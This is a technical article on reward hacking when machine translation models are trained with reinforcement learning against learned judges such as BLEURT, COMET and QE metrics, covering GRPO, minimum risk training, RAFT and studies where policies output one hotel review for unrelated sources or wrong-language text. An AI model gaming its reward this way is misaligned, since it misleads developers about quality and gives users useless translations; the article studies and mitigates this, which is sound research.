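# Reward hacking against learned judges in reinforcement learning for machine translation

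## How a translation model is trained against a learned judge

Machine translation automatically converts text from one human language into another. Many current systems are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train such a model to imitate human translations of source sentences. Imitation alone can improve the model only so far, because a sentence has many good translations and the data usually contain one. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own translations, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce translations like those that scored well.

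People are too slow and too expensive to score every output, so the scores come from a learned judge, a model trained to predict how good people would find a translation. The judge makes mistakes, and the translation model can learn to produce outputs that the judge scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. In translation, it has led to text in the wrong language, content missing from the source, and stock sentences that score highly whatever the source.

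### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. At each step, the policy receives a source sentence and samples several candidate translations, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The judge then gives each candidate a numerical score, called the reward, without any person reading the translations. The training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring candidates more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with other sentences.

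The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's reward for translation $y$ of source $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the initial policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The penalty is used because judges are imperfect, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A policy that stays close to its starting point mostly writes the kind of text it wrote before, which the judge is more likely to score reliably than unusual text.

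*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm first built for mathematics that translation researchers have since taken up. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each candidate with the others sampled for the same source. For a group of $G$ candidates with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of candidate $i$ is

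$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage pushes the candidate's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The full objective, in the form that Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, used for translation, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

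where $\rho_i$ is the candidate's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Clipping limits the size of a step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value Feng and colleagues chose, a well-scored candidate brings no further gain once it has become 20 per cent more likely. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio token by token, and every token of a candidate receives the same advantage, so a translation with one bad clause and a high score has the bad clause reinforced along with the rest.

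The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04 and sampled 64 outputs per question. It estimated the divergence at each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the estimate is about 0.19, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a penalty of about 0.008. Some translation researchers have removed the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. Feng and colleagues, who sampled 8 candidates per source, did so because the penalty restricted the policy's exploration of different response lengths. *SSR-Zero* (2025), which trained models for English and Chinese with 16 candidates per source, also set $\beta$ to zero and reported better performance that way. These runs still use clipping, which limits how far the policy moves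 in each step but not how far it can move from the reference model over the whole run.

### One group of four

Suppose the policy samples four translations of a sentence. Three are sound, but the fourth adds a claim that the source does not make, and the judge overrates it.

| Candidate | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | −0.03 | −0.56 |
| Sound | 0.82 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
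| Sound | 0.78 | −0.05 | −0.93 |
| Faulty | 0.92 | +0.09 | +1.67 |

The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is about 0.054 when the sum of squared deviations is divided by four. Some software divides by three instead, which gives the faulty candidate an advantage of +1.45. The update makes the faulty translation more likely and all three sound ones less likely. The candidate at 0.82 becomes less likely only because the faulty one raises the group's mean. Without the faulty candidate, the mean would be 0.80 and the advantage of the 0.82 candidate would be about +1.22.

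The size of the judge's mistake hardly matters compared with the order in which it ranks the candidates. If every gap in the table were ten times smaller, the advantages would stay the same, because the standard deviation would shrink too. A far bigger overestimate wouldn't do much more damage either, since no candidate in a group of four can have an advantage above √3, about 1.73. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO learns only from relative quality within the group, so a judge that ranks two candidates the wrong way round sends the update in the wrong direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to leave out the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to groups whose scores vary little. The size of the gaps would then affect the advantages, but here the faulty candidate would still have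 the only positive one, +0.09.

Under this formula, when all four candidates receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the sentence. If the scores differ, training makes the least bad candidate more likely, even when all four are bad.

A single group like this one does little harm. If the judge's errors were random, they would largely cancel over thousands of sentences. But when the judge overrates a whole class of outputs, every group that contains one moves the model toward that class, and each update makes such outputs more likely to appear in later samples.

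### Kinds of judge

A scalar judge outputs one number directly. Common families in translation are BLEURT, COMET and MetricX. COMET-22, for example, is a multilingual text encoder fine-tuned on human scores from the 2017 to 2019 evaluations at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and on a further corpus of rated translations. Developers can also train a judge on comparisons between translations. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits scores $s$ so that the probability of people preferring translation A to translation B equals $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. After training, the judge may still score one translation at a time.

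A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict, often after some written reasoning, and software extracts the score from the text. In an early version, Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, prompted GPT models for a score between 0 and 100. GPT-4 ranked whole translation systems better than any other metric in their comparison, but when it had no human translation to compare against, 60.6 per cent of its scores were exactly 95. If the scores were independent draws, about one in seven GRPO groups of four candidates would consist entirely of 95s and give the policy no training signal. Candidates for the same source probably tie even more often than that. Yang and colleagues found the same problem, which they call score saturation, in generative judges that rate candidates separately.

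Pairwise and groupwise judges compare translations instead of rating each one separately. A pairwise judge picks the better of two translations. Turning its verdicts into rewards for a group requires something like a tournament, and comparing all pairs among eight candidates takes 28 calls to the judge for one source sentence. A groupwise judge evaluates the whole group at once. Yang and colleagues built one that writes a comparative analysis, then a ranking, then a score for each candidate that must agree with the ranking. These scores have meaning only within the group, which is enough for GRPO because it uses each candidate's reward relative to the others in its group.

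Reference-based judges compare a translation with a human one, while quality estimation (QE) judges compare it only with the source. Training with a QE judge therefore doesn't require human translations, which let Yang and colleagues pair source sentences with target languages for which their data had no translation. But a QE judge is given no example of an acceptable translation.

WMT tests all these kinds of judges against human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports that large language models were the best judges of which translation system was better overall, but did worse at ranking different translations of the same segment. Much simpler reference-based measures took the top three clusters in that segment-level test, including chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares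 with the reference. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and want further analysis before anyone relies on it. The segment-level test is the relevant one for GRPO, which uses the judge only to rank translations of the same source. The 2025 round also included test sets built to expose weaknesses, and these revealed three that a policy can run into during training: automatic judges rewarded fluent text unrelated to the source, behaved erratically on low-quality outputs, and agreed poorly with people in low-resource languages.

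### Evaluation metrics and reward models

Most of these judges began as metrics for comparing finished systems and only later became sources of reward. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and metrics are closer than their literatures suggest. Around 2016, researchers began to train neural translation systems directly on metric scores, using reinforcement learning or the related method of minimum risk training. Metrics then, such as BLEU, counted words shared with a reference, and models learned to produce text that contained the right words but did not read as language. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem, and a standard path from evaluation to reward formed. BLEURT, for example, appeared in 2020, was tested in WMT's evaluation of metrics that year, and served as a reward in 2021.

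Reward models for chatbots come from a different line of work, which began with human feedback on games and robot control and moved to text with summarisation. In Gehrmann's citation analysis, citations between the fields make up under 10 per cent of the total. He also ran a small experiment on a reward-model benchmark where the model must pick the translation that people rated higher, so guessing scores 50 per cent. He compared CometKiwi, a 2022 QE metric with 550 million parameters, with the two best language models on the benchmark's hard subset.

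| Accuracy (%) | German→English | English→German | Chinese→English | English→Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The old metric comes out ahead for translation into Chinese and nearly ties for German, but it is barely better than guessing for English. Gehrmann says less about the English result. His argument that reward modellers should test metrics as baselines still holds, but the figures also show that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the direction of translation.

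According to Gehrmann, metrics generally differ from reward models in that they tend to measure something narrow, while reward models cover many tasks. In translation this difference mostly disappears, and the same model can serve as both. Feng and colleagues, for example, used COMETKiwi as a reward and also reported COMETKiwi scores in their results. Gehrmann advises against substituting one for the other, citing Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A held-out judge, one not used in training, gives better evidence, but how much better depends on whether its errors resemble those of the judge used as the reward. In another of Gehrmann's experiments, on whether summaries were faithful to their articles, two leading reasoning models agreed on 89 per cent of cases, while human raters had agreed on 73 per cent. He takes this as a sign that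 the models rely on similar features, which could lead them to make the same errors.

### How people rate translations

Researchers check the judges against human ratings, and most trained judges also learned from such ratings. Researchers collect most of these ratings using one of two protocols.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained annotators mark each error in a translation and label its category, such as accuracy or fluency, and its severity. A formula then converts these labels into a score. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, the penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment so garbled that its errors can't be separated. They chose 5 for major errors after testing weights from 1 to 10 to find which ranked systems stably while still distinguishing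 between them. The choice of raters matters a great deal. For Chinese to English, crowd workers at WMT 2020 ranked one human translation last of nine entries, while professional translators using MQM ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) keeps MQM's marking of errors as minor or major but drops its error categories, then asks the annotator for an overall score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, gives the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", translated into German with a verb that means typing something in. The wrong verb also brings the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans for one mistake, and a formula would have deducted points for both. The annotator gave the translation 70. In a test on English to German, ESA ranked 94.9 per cent of system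 pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings, without needing MQM specialists.

Absolute numbers from either protocol are hard to compare across studies. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated MQM on the same material with different annotators, the new annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's had marked 3.37. A fall in human scores therefore means much more when the same raters assess the policy before and after training under the same instructions than when the scores come from different studies. A recent variant, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), has annotators mark and score several translations of a document side by side.

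At WMT 2025, professional annotators used MQM for two of the language pairs that people assessed and ESA for the rest, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025). The organisers had already released an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025). They warned there that metrics may favour systems that use QE or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among candidate translations, and that the human ranking would supersede the automatic one.

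### What counts as reward hacking

Gehrmann, following earlier work on AI safety, describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward model without learning the intended behaviour. Three observations together are enough to identify it in a training run: the reward rises, an independent measure of quality (ideally human ratings, otherwise a held-out judge) falls, and the outputs show a pattern that explains both changes. Yang and colleagues describe such a pattern in policies that began answering in English when asked for another language. A judge that measures meaning but doesn't check the language can score an English answer highly, even though it is useless to a reader who wanted Russian.

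The third observation best separates reward hacking from mere disagreement between metrics. Feng and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models, one with BLEU as the reward, one with COMETKiwi and one with the sum of the two. For Chinese to English, all three scored higher than the starting model on BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, another learned metric that was not used in training. The model trained on the sum scored highest on BLEU, while the model trained on COMETKiwi scored highest on both learned metrics. This disagreement is harmless because the metrics reward somewhat different styles, and each model moved towards the style that its own reward scored more highly.

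Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on BLEU is a less clear case. From Chinese to English, its BLEU score rose from 18.23 to 23.56, while COMETKiwi fell from 68.27 to 65.35 and XCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. If one trusts the learned metrics as a measure of quality, these scores arguably provide the first two observations. The third requires someone to read the translations, because the scores don't show whether the model lost meaning to match words or only moved to wording that learned metrics score lower.

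Unlike reward hacking, an ordinary training failure does not raise the reward. Feng and colleagues required the policy to put its translation between set tags, and gave −3 to any output that broke the format and at least 1 to any that kept it. A policy that forgot the tags would produce useless output, but its reward would drop at once, so it would not have exploited the judge. A run in which nearly all candidates tie will stall with a flat reward, which only wastes computing time. Overoptimisation describes a run that has gone past the point at which a rising reward still brings rising quality. Reward hacking is often the reason, but a curve can show that the run has passed this point without showing how the policy exploited the judge, or whether it did.

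## BLEURT and the output that scores well for every source

Two early studies used BLEURT as the reward for a translation model, and their results seem to contradict each other. In the 2021 study, crowd workers slightly preferred the trained models' translations. In the 2023 study, the policy produced the same hotel review for more than a third of its test sentences. Both studies used small networks trained from scratch and predate the use of GRPO on large language models for translation. Translation researchers have since moved to other rewards. *RIVAL* (2025) lists, among others, token-level scores from XCOMET and mixtures of fixed rules with metrics.

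### Minimum risk training

The 2023 study used minimum risk training, a method from older statistical systems that Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation. For each source sentence, the method collects a set of candidate translations, assigns each a cost, and minimises the expected cost under the policy's own probabilities. The cost $\Delta$ is usually a metric's score with the sign reversed. With $S(x)$ as the set of candidates for source $x$ and $y^*$ as the human translation, the loss is

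$$R(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y^*)}\ \sum_{y\in S(x)} Q(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*), \qquad Q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S(x)}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ rescales the policy's probabilities so that they sum to one over the candidates, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours the more likely ones. A sentence has too many possible translations to list, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 and added the human translation to the set.

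In their worked example, three candidates have costs of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected cost of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83.

Differentiating the loss for one source shows how close the method is to GRPO:

$$\nabla_\theta R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S(x)} Q(y\mid x)\,\big[\Delta(y,y^*)-\bar\Delta\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

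where $\bar\Delta$ is the average cost weighted by $Q$. Like GRPO's advantage, the term in brackets measures a candidate against the average of its group. But this loss has no KL penalty.

### Training against one metric at a time

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained policies against one metric at a time and tracked the scores of all the others. The six metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, and the scalar judges BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. BERTScore matches words by their representations in a language model, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Yan and colleagues ran UniTE both with and without the source sentence, and covered English paired with German, Chinese and Finnish in both directions, for a total of 42 runs.

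For each translation direction, they first trained a standard Transformer on between 1.3 and 4.3 million sentence pairs. They then switched to minimum risk training, with 12 candidates per source from beam search, which looks for the translations to which the policy assigns the highest probability. They kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the metric used as the reward.

In most runs, the other metrics rose a little and then slipped. The results of the BLEURT runs differed by translation direction. The table gives the percentage change in each score from the start of minimum risk training to BLEURT's peak. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that a positive score became negative.

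| Direction | Steps to BLEURT's peak | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | UniTE (without source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→German | 5,750 | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |
| English→Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0 | −96.8 | −349.4 | −465.7 |
| English→Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2 | −51.2 | −8.0 | −10.4 |
| German→English | 100 | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Chinese→English | 550 | +1.7 | −7.1 | +12.0 | +18.7 |
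| Finnish→English | 250 | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

Yan and colleagues translated the English→German test set with the checkpoint that BLEURT rated highest. One output appeared 689 times, and another, different only in one capital letter, appeared 386 times. Together, the model gave these two outputs for 36 per cent of the 3,003 test sentences. The text begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (the hotel's location was basically excellent), goes on to praise the staff, and includes "hilfehilfsbereit", which isn't a German word.

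Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation, meaning an output that a metric scores highly against any reference, related or not. BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, and on the version they used, BLEURT-20, Google Research says that scores run roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for a perfect one. The German hotel review scored as follows against three unrelated references, one of them an English sentence:

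| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0.87 |
| a | 0.90 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.83 |

This is clearly reward hacking. The reward rose while every other metric fell, and the outputs explain both changes. Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings, but a hotel review is obviously not a translation of an unrelated news sentence.

BARTScore had universal translations too. With BARTScore as the reward for German→English, the policy produced "Mallorca!" over and over, and the two most frequent versions made up 9 per cent of the test outputs. Optimising BARTScore drove COMET below zero in five of the six directions. In the sixth, Finnish→English, COMET fell by only 2.6 per cent.

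No such collapse occurred with COMET or UniTE as the reward, and Yan and colleagues tentatively call these metrics more robust. But when they optimised the version of UniTE that uses the source for English→German, BLEU fell by 39 per cent, BERTScore by 15 and COMET by 4. They attribute the falling BLEU in these runs to the model choosing different words with the same meaning, which could be right but doesn't obviously account for the drop in COMET. COMET and UniTE also build on the same pre-trained language model, XLM-RoBERTa, and their scores tend to move together. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot expose a flaw that all the metrics share. Reward hacking is still a problem in multilingual translation, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) is about reducing it.

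### Why the hotel review scored so highly

Yan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is bias in the training data. They trained the policy on the WMT14 English–German corpus, which contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, and "The room was clean and comfortable" recurs in the examples they print. The policy can easily learn to produce such sentences whatever the source, and BLEURT's high scores then reinforce them.

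That explains the policy's behavior better than BLEURT's. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT does not penalize these sentences because its training data come from the translation corpus. But *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the documentation of the released models, lists about 430,000 rated pairs from WMT's evaluations of metrics and about 160,000 synthetic pairs. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) describes the WMT ratings it used as ratings of news text.

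A likelier explanation, though neither study tested it, is that the bad training examples didn't include fluent text about something else. The rated translations were all attempts at the right sentence, and the synthetic bad examples were randomly drawn tokens, so a model could not learn from either to give such text a low score. Some judges at WMT 2025 also rewarded fluent but unrelated text.

The other explanation is how a metric computes its score. BARTScore treats probability as quality, and a language model assigns high probability to simple repetition. Yan and colleagues also tried a reversed version, which measures how probable the reference is given the translation. With this version, the policy learned universal suffixes, strings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

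Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such faults. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* showed this in 2022 with an artificial task, generating valid sequences of numbers. In the judge's training data, almost all the invalid sequences had a repetition among their last nine numbers. The judge was 99.9 per cent accurate on test examples from the same data, but the policy trained against it learned to avoid repetition, and 92.8 per cent of the sequences it produced that way were wrong. Small edits to existing translations probably wouldn't have uncovered the hotel review either. When *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) altered words and characters, it found the opposite fault, metrics that penalised the altered translations too heavily.

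### Adding a token-level constraint

BLEURT scores a whole sentence at once, so Yan and colleagues added a term that depends on individual tokens:

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{MRT}}$ is the minimum risk loss. $L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood, the loss from the first, imitative stage of training. It grows when the policy gives a low probability to any token of the human translation. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on a hotel review gives very little to the correct words, so $L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ becomes large. This term acts much like a KL penalty, except that it keeps the policy close to human translations rather than to an earlier copy of itself.

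They tested this on English→German with BLEURT as the reward. As the weight on the second term grew, the other metrics fell less and eventually stopped falling. The results were best with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore held steady while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Stopping the unconstrained run before it collapsed gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but lower BLEU and BERTScore.

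Combining BLEURT with a second metric also prevented the collapse, much as later systems add BLEU to a learned reward. When the second metric was COMET, COMET and UniTE scores both rose by about 14.5 per cent. The UniTE gain is better evidence because UniTE was not part of the reward, though its similarity to COMET weakens that evidence.

Yan and colleagues also measured how varied the outputs were, using the entropy of their frequencies. If all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy is 11.55 bits, and the human translations reached that figure. The policy trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58, the entropy of about 96 equally common sentences. Both combined rewards brought it back to 11.55, which confirms that the policy no longer repeated outputs, but entropy doesn't measure whether people would like the translations better.

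### When optimising BLEURT seemed to help

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, tested with human judges whether a policy trained on BLEURT would improve or just learn to exploit the metric with meaningless text. They used BLEURT-Base, an earlier, English-only version, and trained policies to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English.

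Minimum risk training took too much memory with two large networks running together, so they devised a cheaper loss. For each source, beam search produced ten candidates, and the loss used only the ones that BLEURT rated best, $y^+$, and worst, $y^-$:

$$L=\max\big(0,\ m-s_\theta(y^+)+s_\theta(y^-)\big),\qquad m=\alpha\,\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the policy's score for a candidate, $r$ is the BLEURT score, and $\alpha$ now scales the margin $m$. Training widens the gap between the two candidates until it reaches the margin. Shu and colleagues checked the reward on validation data every 20 iterations and kept the best checkpoint.

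BLEURT rose by 11 to 80 per cent across the four languages. BLEU hardly changed for Romanian, but fell from 30.21 to 28.94 for German, from 34.20 to 33.07 for Russian, and from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese.

For those last three languages, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare translations from pairs of models without knowing which model wrote which. For each pair of models, there were 50 comparisons per language, and three workers judged each comparison. The workers rated adequacy (whether the translation stays relevant to the original meaning), fluency, and coverage (how much of the meaning it retains). They could compare the translations with a human one, so they didn't need to know the source language. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which most workers preferred the BLEURT-trained model, then the percentage in which most preferred the starting model.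 Nearly all the rest were ties.

| Source language | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21 / 19 | 17 / 20 | 23 / 12 |
| Russian | 26 / 19 | 22 / 22 | 25 / 18 |
| Japanese | 26 / 29 | 24 / 22 | 22 / 20 |
| Combined | 24 / 22 | 21 / 21 | 23 / 17 |

The sample is too small for the coverage result to be the clear sign of improvement that Shu and colleagues call it. With at most 150 comparisons, 23 against 17 per cent is about 35 wins to 26, and a fair coin would produce a gap at least that wide roughly three times in ten. Their models trained on a smoothed form of BLEU also beat the starting models on coverage, by 22 to 16 per cent, and beat them on adequacy by 26 to 16. In the direct comparison, the BLEURT-trained models did slightly better than the BLEU-trained ones on both measures.

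Still, these policies were not producing nonsense. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. But they noticed that BLEURT could give very different scores to two sentences that were identical except that one had the wrong surname.

### Why one study saw a collapse and the other did not

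The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shu and colleagues trained only policies that translate into English, and in the other study BLEURT caused no collapse in that direction either. Both studies included German→English, using the WMT14 corpus and a Transformer of the same standard size, and in both BLEURT rose while BLEU fell slightly. The starting model is therefore an unlikely cause. The English half of the corpus also contained the hotel reviews, which suggests that repetitive training data were not enough by themselves.

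The remaining explanations are inferences. One is that BLEURT-20 judges English more accurately than other languages. The research behind that version, *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021), used training ratings in 12 languages, heavily skewed towards English. German, Chinese and Finnish were among the 12, but with less data the model may have learned less about recognising bad text in them. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, however, reports a correlation with human ratings of 0.520 for translation out of English and only 0.228 for translation into it. The two figures come from different sets of translations, so they don't show that BLEURT-20 is better outside English, but anyone choosing a reward by them would have expected more trouble with translation into English than out of it.

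Training length mattered in the English→German run, where an early checkpoint would have looked much like the successful 2021 result from Shu and colleagues. But early stopping probably doesn't explain why their training avoided collapse, because both studies kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, and for English→German that rule selected the collapsed policy. In the runs into English, BLEURT peaked within 550 steps, which suggests that the policy had found no exploit to raise the score further.

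The difference in losses may also have contributed. The margin loss drops to zero once the policy separates the best and worst candidates by a large enough margin, while minimum risk training keeps rewarding any further shift of probability towards the highest-scoring candidate. We don't know how much this mattered, because neither study tried the other's loss and Shu and colleagues did not train any policy to translate out of English.

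## Quality estimation rewards that rise while translations get worse

A QE judge is easier to exploit than BLEURT because it scores the output using only the source, whereas a policy trained on BLEURT had to find text that scored well against any human translation. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies against three QE judges and found that the reward often kept rising after the translations began to get worse. They traced much of the decline to two kinds of error and wrote simple rules to catch them.

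### Training on the best of eight candidates

He and colleagues used RAFT, reward-ranked fine-tuning, which is simpler than GRPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 source sentences.
2. Sample eight translations of each sentence from the current policy.
3. Score them with the QE judge and keep only the highest-scoring one.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the 1,024 winners as if they were human translations, then start again with the updated policy.

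RAFT leaves lower-scoring translations out of training, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad translation. This version also has no KL penalty.

All three judges were scalar. COMET-QE-DA was trained on Direct Assessment ratings, in which people give each translation one overall score. COMET-QE-MQM is the same model after further training on MQM ratings. UniTE-MUP can use the source, a reference or both, but here it used only the source.

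As policies, He and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model trained mostly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model that covers 200 languages. They trained LLaMA for 10 rounds and NLLB for 20. The high-resource setting paired English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource setting paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. In each setting, each policy handled all four translation directions, after ordinary fine-tuning on 2 million sentence pairs for the high-resource languages or 200,000 for the low-resource ones. Three judges, two policies and two settings gave 12 combinations.

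Their main held-out judge was BLEURT-20, the version with the universal hotel review flaw. The flaw matters less here because the policy was not trained on BLEURT's scores. They also reported chrF and the reference-based version of COMET.

### Where reward and quality separate

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, quality fell while the reward rose in three of the four settings. In two of them, BLEURT climbed for a while and then dropped. In the worst, it fell from the start of training. The test scores suggest that this was NLLB on the low-resource pairs, where choosing the best checkpoint on development data did not save the run:

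| Direction | BLEURT, before → after | COMET, before → after | chrF, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Ukrainian | 70.2 → 72.5 | 83.1 → 85.2 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian→English | 62.7 → 33.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian→Czech | 61.5 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 70.5 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 43.4 → 30.1 | 57.3 → 73.8 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe off-target errors that COMET largely did not detect. For Czech→Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points while chrF, which measures character sequences shared with a reference translation, collapsed. COMET scored this policy at 73.8 and the one they later trained with their rules at 72.0, although the later policy had a higher chrF, at 43.3. COMET and COMET-QE are closely related models that were trained on overlapping WMT ratings, so COMET was not an independent check even though it was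 held out.

One Chinese→English example shows what the judge rewarded. The source is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky.

| Output | COMET-QE-DA score |
|---|---|
| A correct English translation of the heading | 2.84 |
| The same heading followed by five invented rules, such as never drinking alone | 5.60 |
| A translation into German | 4.58 |

The German output conveys the meaning, and the judge's input doesn't indicate which language the user requested. The invented rules are harder to explain. A list may look like a natural continuation because the heading ends in a colon, but this is a guess.

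He et al. grouped the common faults into length errors, which include repetition, and off-target errors, which include copying the source. They also saw hallucinations (content with no basis in the source) that fit neither group.

### How a rare error takes over

Both kinds of error stayed uncommon through the early and middle rounds, then rose sharply. Selecting the best of eight candidates can produce this pattern even when an error is very rare at first.

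Suppose 1 per cent of candidate translations have a fault, and the judge always scores a faulty candidate above a sound one. The top-scoring candidate in a group of eight is then faulty with probability $1-0.99^8$, or about 7.7 per cent. If each updated policy produced faulty candidates at the rate found among the previous round's top scorers, that probability would rise to 47 per cent in the second round and 99 per cent in the third.

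Real training is slower, because one round of fine-tuning changes the policy only a little and the judge does not favour every fault. A developer who reads a hundred outputs early in a run could easily see nothing wrong.

### Two rules and a penalty

The remedy changes the reward for any output that breaks one of two rules:

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x|\notin[L,U]\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{lang}(y)\neq \text{target language}\\[2pt] r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

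Here $|y|/|x|$ is the length of the translation divided by the length of the source, in tokens, and $\mathrm{lang}(y)$ is the verdict of an off-the-shelf language detector. He and colleagues made the penalty $P$ infinite, so a rule-breaking candidate cannot beat an acceptable one. (The paper gives $P$ as minus infinity, but subtracting that would raise the reward, so the sign must be a slip.)

They set the limits $L$ and $U$ separately for each language pair, to cover the most frequent 50 per cent of length ratios in the fine-tuning data. If that means half of the sentence pairs, the rule would reject the other half of the translations in that data. RAFT can use such a strict rule because it needs only one acceptable candidate in eight.

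The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test sets. The first figure in each pair is without the penalty and the second is with it.

| Policy and language pairs | Before RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
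| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

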